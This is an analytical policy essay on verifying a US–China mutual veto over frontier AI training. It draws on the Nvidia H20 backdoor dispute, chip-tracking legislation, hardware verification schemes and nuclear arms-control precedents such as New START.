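Goldstein and Salib end with a story from the 1985 Geneva summit. During a walk, Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. Goldstein and Salib compare advanced AI to the aliens. Reagan's offer to share missile defense, which Gorbachev turned down, is a closer comparison because it concerned an actual technology that one side expected to develop first.

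The laboratory has one clear advantage over Reagan's offer because China's researchers would be there from the start, so China would not have to wait for a future president to deliver a finished system. If the project collapsed, they would take home much of what they had learned. For the same reason, an American government that wanted to preserve its lead would have little interest in joining.

Joint ownership of the laboratory might let either government block a training run there, depending on the voting rules, which Goldstein and Salib do not specify. It would not let China stop a run at another American company, or the United States stop one at a secret Chinese site. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory staying ahead of every competitor, so that no outside project could give one country a decisive advantage.

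Baruch also wanted his authority to lead the world in its field, but he proposed giving it a monopoly on dangerous work. OpenSeek would have no such monopoly, so a government that feared losing control of the laboratory could keep its best researchers at home, and the laboratory might fall behind without either country breaking a rule. To prevent this, the United States and China would have to forbid frontier training anywhere else and enforce the ban with inspectors or locked chips.

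## Whether each side could trust the chips: the Nvidia H20 dispute

Locked chips could enforce such a ban only if both governments believed the locks worked as described. In 2025, Chinese regulators suspected that the United States could track the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and switch it off remotely. Under a mutual veto, both governments would knowingly accept an off switch in every covered chip, but each would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing else in the hardware.

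### The summons of July 2025

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so in late 2023 it designed the H20 to stay within the limits. The chip had 15–30% of the H100's performance and brought in 80% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, according to 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC to meet Chinese demand, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025).

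Meanwhile, members of Congress wanted to stop smugglers from taking more powerful chips to China. In May 2025, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton proposed a bill the same month that would make location checks mandatory.

On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20. A back door is a hidden way to control a device or read its data. The regulator pointed to the American proposals to track chips, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Even if true, this would show that Nvidia could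 build such functions but not that the H20 had them.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would let someone control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). It then argued against built-in controls more broadly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while keeping a way for officials to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its back door made people less willing to trust it.

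Nvidia's warning about hackers would still apply to a veto that both countries had openly accepted, though its complaint about secrecy would not. Someone who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to stop a whole data center or free it from the veto.

### What happened to Chinese purchases

By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work. This suggests the security concern was at least partly real, though Beijing also had a commercial reason to steer buyers toward Huawei. On August 22, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had answered China's questions and made it very clear that the H20 had no back door.

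In January 2026, Washington opened the market further with new rules that allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, Newsday reported. By early December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion in China in the previous quarter.

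Chinese suspicion also extended to American software. Georgetown University professor Mark MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall models made by the American company Anthropic. The authorities said security flaws in the models allowed the United States to watch what users did.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

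Lawmakers loosened the Chip Security Act as it moved through Congress. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required every exported AI chip to have a mechanism for checking its location. A March 2026 version would let the government accept audits or legal declarations instead of location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that later version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

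A location tracker could work by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must have come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away. The check shows roughly where the chip is but does not let the server stop the chip.

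In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding the measure to the annual defense bill. The text states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, but it does not forbid them either. It also directs the department to study ways to prevent unauthorized use of exported chips and lets the department require stronger mechanisms later, so the text might not reassure Beijing.

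In July, the Chinese government denounced this measure and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding them to the defense bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

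The industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Foster said that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 30, Nvidia announced it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling.

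Foster's account makes the Chinese regulator's claim about tracking more plausible, but it isn't evidence of a hidden shutdown function. The American proposals are also one-sided. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, but a mutual veto would require American data centers to accept locks that Beijing could check.

### An off switch outside the chip

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic said that it would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users. The US government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). MacCarthy was probably referring to this when he wrote a month later of the surprise revelation of an effective "kill switch" for American AI. He argued that other countries would hesitate to give up Chinese models if American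 ones could become unavailable overnight.

The order could be enforced without a back door because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. A Chinese company that owns an H20 is less vulnerable, because the chip keeps working when relations worsen, unless it contains a hidden off switch. Chips that needed an American operating license would put the company in a similar position to Anthropic's foreign customers. China might accept that in return for the same power over American chips, but it would want to be sure it really had that power.

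### How a hidden flaw gets into a chip

Engineers write a description of what each circuit in a chip should do. Software turns the description into a layout of transistors, a factory prints it onto silicon, and the manufacturer loads firmware onto the finished chip. Someone can add a back door at any of these stages.

An engineer designing the chip could add a small circuit that skips the license check when the chip receives one particular 128-bit number. The chip would pass every normal test, and trying every possible number at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. The circuit itself would also be hard to find. A back door as large as the 40,000-transistor signature checker in Ansari's example would use one two-millionth of an H100's transistors, and a simple one could be much smaller. The engineer could also disguise the back door as an honest mistake.

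A factory could alter the layout after reviewers approve the design, perhaps in only some chips. It could also change the electrical properties of a few transistors without changing their shape, a change that a picture of the wiring might not show.

The manufacturer could invalidate an inspection by installing different firmware the next day. Under a veto, both governments would have to sign each update, but the chip itself would enforce that rule, so a hidden way around the signature check would let one government install any firmware it liked.

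To examine a chip's transistors closely, engineers usually have to grind it away layer by layer, so they can inspect only a sample of the chips that a data center will use. If a factory has altered a share *p* of the chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling therefore protects well against a government that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, provided that inspectors can recognize the alteration. It does not protect against a flaw in the approved design, because every chip in the sample will match that design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists even comparing a scanned chip with its design as an open research problem.

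The maker therefore has the advantage. It needs only one hidden flaw and can choose where to put it, while an inspector has to rule out flaws everywhere. The maker also knows unpublished parts of the design and may keep keys that let it change the firmware later.

### Two supply chains

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips in China, where SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes most of them.

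The H20 dispute concerned chips that one country had designed and the other used. Under a veto, each government would also have to worry about chips that its rival both designed and used. Beijing would fear that Nvidia chips in American data centers could secretly ignore the Chinese key. Washington would have the same fear about Huawei chips in China, and might find them harder to check because the designer, the factory and the data centers would all be under Beijing's authority. Taiwan's role does not make Nvidia's supply chain neutral, because Beijing claims the island and TSMC depends heavily on American customers.

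Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee factories that make flexHEG devices. A government could corrupt the manufacturing process, divert finished devices to a secret data center, or tamper with devices after they are installed. Overseeing SMIC might become harder if the American and Chinese chip industries separate further. Another bill that Scott backed would restrict sales of foreign chipmaking machines to China and require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to seek American permission to service restricted machines. The engineers who maintain those machines are among the outsiders who see inside Chinese chip factories.

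### Open review and a new joint design

One answer is for experts from both countries to review the open design of the guarantee processor together. Aarne and Petrie point to existing work that engineers could build on, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open designs for security hardware, and seL4, the core of a secure operating system. They expect a patient public review to produce safer hardware than commercial development, in which companies rush to release new chips and buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are.

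A published design can still hide a deliberate weakness. Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on, was public, but it contained constants that its designers had not adequately explained. Whoever chose those constants might have been able to predict the numbers. Many people suspect that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, weakened the standard on purpose. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require designers to justify every choice to the reviewers.

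A suspicious enough government might still refuse to rely on a design its rival had started. American and Chinese engineers could instead create a new one together, with each team able to reject any feature the other could not explain. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most useful for the secure enclosure, the sealed case around the chip. Nobody can prove that a metal case will resist every tool in the way mathematicians can prove that some software follows its specification.

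Joint design would take time and teach both governments exactly how the protections worked, which could help them look for weaknesses to exploit. Neither approach shows that a factory built what the engineers agreed on.

### Two processors that must agree

If the two countries could not trust a shared processor, each AI chip could have two processors, one designed and made by each bloc. Every message to or from the AI chip would pass through both. The processors would follow the same published rules, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with two rival blocs whose members trust one another. They expect the extra hardware to be affordable if it raised the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. Other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs were not colluding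 against them.

Suppose the United States has secretly programmed its own processors to approve frontier training runs without China's signature, and an American company tries to start one. The American processor approves the run and the Chinese one rejects it. Because their outputs differ, the device locks and the run fails. The same comparison could stop a Chinese processor from secretly copying the company's data into its output. It would not catch information that the processor leaked in other ways, such as by slightly varying its power use, unless engineers measured that too.

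If both processors are compromised in the same way, both will approve the forbidden run and the device will detect nothing. The United States could arrange this without China's cooperation, because it would already control its own processor and would need to find only one suitable flaw in the Chinese one. Using the same open design for both would make this easier, because a mistake in the design would appear in both. Separate teams building the processors from a common specification would be less likely to make the same mistake. But the specification would have to be extremely exact, or uncompromised processors would sometimes give different results and shut down unnecessarily.

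A country could also make its processor disagree on purpose. A Chinese processor in an American data center might contain a hidden timer, set at the factory, that made it produce wrong answers from a certain date. Every device with such a processor would then lock down. China could stop the chips this way without openly refusing a signature or waiting for a license to expire, and it could blame a defect. The United States could do the same to Chinese data centers through the American processors there. Both countries would therefore have a hidden kill switch, which the design was meant to prevent.

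Records of each processor's inputs and outputs would help settle who was at fault. Because the rules would be public, engineers could repeat the calculation on a separate machine and see which processor had got it wrong. But the chips would stay locked in the meantime, and an accidental fault might look the same as a deliberate one.

A third processor could break the tie, but then China's veto would depend on whoever made that processor. If the American processor were rigged and the third one agreed with it, the two could approve a run that the Chinese processor correctly rejected. It might be safer for the device to fall back to the baseline ruleset after a mismatch, but a circuit that both sides trust would have to enforce the fallback.

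Paired processors also leave the AI chip itself unchecked. They could block a secret shutdown command from reaching an Nvidia chip if the Chinese processor recognized the command, but they could not stop a timer already inside the chip or a command disguised as ordinary training data.

### Enclosures inside enclosures

The circuit that compares the two processors' outputs needs protection, because an owner who could replace it would not need to corrupt either processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one secure enclosure inside another, each designed and made by a different bloc. An American team that knew a secret way into the American enclosure would still have to get through the Chinese one.

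Both layers might still have accidental weaknesses, and engineers would have to get power, cooling and data through two sets of sensitive walls. A bloc could also secretly design its layer to trigger the self-destruct mechanism even if no one had tampered with the enclosure. The damage would be harder to undo than a mismatch between processors.

Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie think keeping the enclosure makers away from the finished devices would prevent them from exploiting many back doors. They do not recommend this exchange for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the license check could let the maker restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways.

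### Checking from outside the chip

Devices outside the AI chips could avoid some of these problems. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, identify untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into the chips. They propose adding two kinds of external monitor to existing data centers. Network taps would record the data chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as electricity use.

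In a sensor-based check of a training run, the operator would first declare which computations its chips had performed. Inspectors would repeat a sample of them on a small group of computers that both countries trusted. They would then compare the declared work with the total implied by the power readings. If the chips had used far more electricity than the declared work required, they might have been doing undeclared work. This method can reveal a secret run even if the chips' own activity records are false, and a power meter is much simpler to inspect than an AI chip.

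Someone still has to make and protect the monitors and trusted computers. Operators might also design code and data to fool the checks. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade both on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs need less preparation, but they depend on people being willing and able to report what they know.

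An external device could stop a forbidden run as well as detect it by cutting the connections between chips, but a false reading could then shut down a data center. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a monitoring system can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. If the US and China were the only parties, this safeguard would remove the veto, because each government would need its rival's approval to stop the rival's training run.

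## What a rival would learn: nuclear inspections and AI data centers

Even a monitor that both countries trusted could reveal far more than whether a rival was keeping an agreement. A government that limits its weapons wants proof that its rival is doing the same, but inspections thorough enough to provide it may also expose weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off and considers it the main obstacle to arms control. A mutual veto would face the same problem, because a keyholder would need information about a training run to judge it.

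### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret and another tries to catch it. The results are similar if both could arm. Suppose that in any given period, the secret effort has a chance λ of succeeding, and the monitoring country has a chance τ of detecting it. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, the arming country has no reason to cheat if

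[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the country loses once its rival finds out that it is cheating. *G* is how much better off the country would be with the weapons than if its rival caught and punished it, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If the secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring has to catch it at least a third of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection rate rises to almost 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fast-moving technology needs close monitoring. AI would need very close monitoring if a secret project could pull far ahead within months.

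The condition sets a minimum for τ, and security sets a maximum, because a country that learns too much from monitoring would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If satellites and spies alone can reach the minimum, the countries can make a deal without inspections.

### Palaces, empty cupboards and missile factories

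Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programs to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors therefore had to examine the people and places that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

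Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That may be too strong, because Iraq also had reason to doubt that the United States would lift its sanctions whatever the inspectors found.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because its military stocks had run dangerously low. The head of the navy feared revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany. China might have a similar worry about AI, because an honest count of its chips would show how many it had smuggled in and how few its own factories could make.

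Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal to a rival, as they did for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States first proposed inspecting almost any missile site at any time, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet visitors might learn about its stealth technology and factories. It later proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged that the inspections would reveal enough to deter serious cheating.

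### Counting warheads without seeing inside them

The START treaty of 1991 made counting easier by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Inspectors only had to check that a missile carried no more than that number. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors had to look more closely.

Under New START, the United States and Russia regularly exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads before the inspectors counted them. If the hosts said an object under a cover was not a warhead, the inspectors could check with a neutron detector. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

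Host officials stayed with the inspectors throughout, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START also allowed each country to watch the other with satellites and banned interference with those satellites.

If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to do more than count them, because a country might hand over fakes. Radiation measurements could expose a fake, but they could also reveal how a real warhead works. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that compares the measurements with those from a genuine warhead and shows only a green or red light. Both countries then have to trust the device's electronics.

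Physicists have proposed a way to check a warhead without recording the secret. Suppose that when inspectors fire neutrons at a genuine warhead, 300 pass through to a certain detector. Before the test, the host secretly loads that detector with a count of 700, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host loads every other detector so that a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000 too. A fake lets through different numbers of neutrons, so the readings show a visible pattern. To stop the host from adjusting the counts to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which loaded detectors to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on a genuine one for comparison. They still need to be sure that the comparison warhead is genuine. Researchers have tried the method on blocks of metal, but no treaty has used it.

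Inspectors use all these methods to answer simple questions, such as how many warheads a missile carries or whether two objects match. They don't need to understand a warhead's design, because every warhead counts the same under the treaty. But one training run could produce a harmless model and another of the same size a dangerous one.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied 24 military technologies and found two features that make arms control difficult. A technology is hard to monitor if its military and civilian versions look alike, and risky to open to inspectors if it is part of many other military and commercial systems. States almost never reached agreements on technologies with both features.

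The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but it is usually isolated from other activities, so inspectors learn little about a country's wider military strength. In 1967 officials in Bonn worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but they did not mention any danger to the country's wider defenses.

Anti-satellite weapons had both features by the late 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning them, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Checking what a spacecraft could do would have required close inspection. The Reagan administration decided that this would reveal too much, and the talks failed.

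Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to follow the same pattern. A military model may look like a civilian one from the outside, and access to its inner workings could expose the many weapons and products that use it. They suggest regulating how countries use AI instead of what they develop, but acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

A veto over training would avoid part of this difficulty because it would cover every run above a certain size, military or civilian, so inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. New START's inspectors, similarly, did not need to know what a warhead was aimed at. But the keyholder would still need a reason to approve one run and refuse another, and each extra detail it asked for could give away a secret.

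### What a keyholder might need to know

The least a company could disclose is that it is planning a frontier run. Beijing would learn that a new American model was coming and might hurry its own project or step up its spying. But Beijing would have almost no basis for a decision, so it could only approve every run or refuse them all.

Beijing would learn much more from the run's size and date. At the speed used earlier for the H100, a run of 10²⁷ operations lasting 100 days would need about 290,000 of those chips. Beijing could therefore estimate how much hardware the company had committed and when the model might be ready. After the release, it could compare the model's abilities with the computation used to judge how efficient American algorithms were. The size and date would be enough to enforce a fixed limit or slow a rival down, but not to recognize an unusually dangerous run.

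A data center's location could help an enemy target it or recruit spies among its staff. The locations of large commercial sites are often already public. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Baker and colleagues consider the location of chips less sensitive than their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Beijing could judge a proposed training run without knowing its location, but its inspectors would need the location to check the chips. Military sites would be harder to open to inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest studying data centers built in containers, which inspectors could check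 and monitor even after a military had moved them to a secret place.

The type of workload is whether the chips are training a new model, improving an old one by reinforcement learning, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated, such as forecasting the weather. A competitor that knew this could learn where a company expected its next advances. A keyholder that wanted to stop only certain kinds of training would need to know the type of workload, but two runs of the same type could still have very different purposes.

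Sometimes inspectors can rule out a large training run without knowing what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still process users' requests efficiently, but could not exchange results with other groups fast enough to take part efficiently in a larger run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the site, but not read any code.

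Code and training data are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a rival that saw them could copy the methods. Scher cites research finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new techniques in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. A rival could therefore test many stolen ideas even if it had too few chips to use them at full scale. But a keyholder would need some description of the method and data to recognize a new kind of training or a model meant for designing weapons.

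The finished model would be the greatest loss, because a rival with a copy could use it immediately or study it for weaknesses. That model does not yet exist when the company first asks for permission. Under staged approval, the keyholder would need test results for the unfinished model but not a copy of it.

The two countries would therefore want to protect different information. American companies have more to lose from revealing code and models because they are ahead, while China may be more reluctant to reveal the number and origin of its chips. Requiring the same information from both would not harm them equally. Under Plan A, American companies would bear much of their loss, since the plan's training data centers would publish their methods.

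### Checking secrets without copying them

Researchers hope to let a rival check code, data and models without seeing them. For an American training run, the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe would work roughly as follows:

1. During the run, the chips or devices on the network calculate a cryptographic commitment for the code and data. This is a short string that ties the company to the exact contents of a file without revealing them.
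2. The company gives these strings to Beijing and keeps the files.
3. Later, it sends encrypted copies of the files to a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the files are the ones the company used.
4. The same computers run tests on the files, including tests that Beijing has kept secret so that the company can't prepare for them. They could also repeat a sample of the training.
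5. Beijing receives only the outcome, which may be a single "pass" or "fail".

Baker and colleagues explain how such a building could protect both sides. China would supply the computers and guard them against tampering. American staff would control everything that left the building, search people on their way out, and block radio signals.

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits, so a rival could not copy it even with a million answers. But one answer can be valuable. If Beijing tested whether the model could break into a certain Chinese computer system, it would learn from a "yes" that the system needed repair, which Washington might not want it to know.

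A bare "fail" would also be hard to act on. The company would want to know what was wrong, and Beijing might want to investigate before refusing a run worth billions of dollars. Human inspectors could follow up on a strange result, but they would remember what they had seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually do this work, because the operators could erase the AI's memory afterwards. Scher similarly proposes using AI to review a company's code and report only apparent violations. Both countries would then need to trust the AI reviewer.

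A neutral operator might reassure them, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival could infiltrate a neutral body, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

### What works today

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They could also interview staff, asking only a narrow list of questions that both countries had approved, to protect other secrets. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, so a large project might be hard to keep secret. Secrecy will become easier as AI systems do more of the research and fewer people know about each project.

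Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it and can prove which program ran. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute used such features to test an AI system confidentially. The technology is not yet secure enough to restrain a government. Intel reported that in 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this and related security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

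The rest of the system needs more work. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, and that the whole system could be ready within a few years. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on the computations inside data centers but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the flexHEG processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. It also estimates that most other methods would need years of research, although inspectors with more physical access could sometimes make up for missing technology.

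These estimates depend on money and political support. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. They estimated that replacing 4 million inadequately secured H100s would cost about $120 billion.

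A company could still try to evade the system by describing its work falsely, doing undeclared work on known chips or using chips that nobody had found. Methods that measure chips from the outside are imprecise, so they may miss a small amount of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining several independent methods and limiting the rules to computations that would take thousands of chips months.

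### Judging a run before it happens

New START's inspectors counted warheads that already existed, and most of the methods above check computations a company has already done. But a keyholder has to decide before a training run begins, so it needs plans and forecasts as well as records.

This makes the trade-off worse, because a plan reveals what a company will do next, while last year's training method may be out of date. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could ease security concerns by delaying verification until some time after the work. That could help an agreement based on inspection, but a keyholder can't veto a run that has already finished.

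Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including advance registration and review of research plans. For a veto, the company could train a small version of the planned model, test it confidentially and use the results to forecast what the full-sized model would do. But Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly at large scale, and that some important ones show their full benefit only at large scale. A small run might therefore make a dangerous plan look safe.

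The company could make a cryptographic commitment to its code and planned data before asking for approval, and the neutral data center could later confirm that the company had used them. This would stop a company from getting approval for one plan and carrying out another, but it would not show that the forecast was right or what the owners intended to do with the model. To judge those, Beijing would have to rely on the company's word, Chinese intelligence or further tests during the run.

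Baker and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement in which each country licenses its own chips but its rival can see every license. The rival would not have to make a decision in advance. It would know which chips were in use but could not stop them, so the arrangement would provide verification but no veto.

### What spies may already know

One reply to these worries is that rivals already know much of what a veto would require companies to disclose. Large data centers are visible from space, and thieves have reportedly stolen many of the designs of leading AI chips. Baker and colleagues point out that such theft may make disclosure less harmful. If Chinese intelligence already knows the size and location of an American project, an official declaration reveals little new information.

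Better spying can also make inspections unnecessary. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later because satellites had become good enough for each country to check the other without entering its territory.

But satellites can't read the code inside a data center. Harack and colleagues think cyberattacks and spies can uncover important information but are unlikely to provide reliable, continuing access to every computation in a rival's data centers. A keyholder would need that access for each new request, and it couldn't be sure that a stolen plan was genuine or complete.

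The reply is therefore strongest for the least sensitive information. If Chinese spies could read all of an American company's code, showing it to Beijing would do little further harm, but Beijing would have little need to ask for it. If they could see only part of the code, official disclosure would fill the gaps and confirm what they had stolen. The company could try to shut out a spy, but a veto would require it to provide the information for every new training run.

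## A veto used as leverage in other disputes: the suspension of New START

Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, worked only while each country admitted the other's inspectors, and a government can stop admitting them because of an unrelated dispute. The Kosovo war interrupted the two countries' cooperation on missile warning in 1999, and the war in Ukraine did more lasting damage to New START. A mutual veto over AI training would let each government withhold consent to the other's training, which is more valuable than access to a missile base.

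### From a pause to a suspension

The treaty took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 the two countries extended it to February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

Inspections stopped in March 2020, early in the pandemic, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Why Did Russia Suspend the New START Treaty?* In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia told the United States it would not let American inspectors return, Atalayar reported. Russia complained that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from traveling, and American officials answered that the inspectors could take commercial flights. Russia also relied on a treaty provision that exempts some facilities from inspection. The State Department considered this a misuse, according to the Arms Control Association's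 *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

The treaty had a joint commission for such problems, but Russia postponed the commission's next meeting a day before it was due to start, citing a decision "at the political level". The rules required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule because of American statements and actions over Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The United States had also linked arms control to Ukraine by breaking off wider arms control talks after the invasion, but it still wanted inspections under the treaty to continue.

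On February 21, 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing from it. He said the West wanted to "inflict a strategic defeat on us and climb all over our nuclear facilities" (CNN, 2023). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that he said NATO experts had helped equip Ukrainian drones that attacked bases for Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and that he mocked NATO for demanding inspections of such sites. Meduza's *Putin suspends participation in New START Treaty* (2023) reports that he also rejected the Western view that the treaty had nothing to do with the war.

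According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said Russia would return to New START only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons, into arms control talks. PISM, a Polish research institute, concluded in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023) that Moscow was threatening an arms race to force concessions over Ukraine.

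The demand about Ukraine supports their reading. But Putin's complaint about the bomber bases was an objection to the inspections themselves. A country at war has reason to keep out visitors who might help its enemy choose targets. Outsiders could not tell how much of the refusal was bargaining and how much was caution. They would face the same problem if Beijing refused to sign an American training run during a crisis over Taiwan.

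### What each side lost and what it kept

Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28, 2023. The United States then withheld its own data. From June 1, it also stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023). Washington said it could reverse these steps, APA (2023) reported.

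Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Russia also promised to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate agreement, according to TASS's *Russia to remain compliant with New START to maintain strategic stability*.

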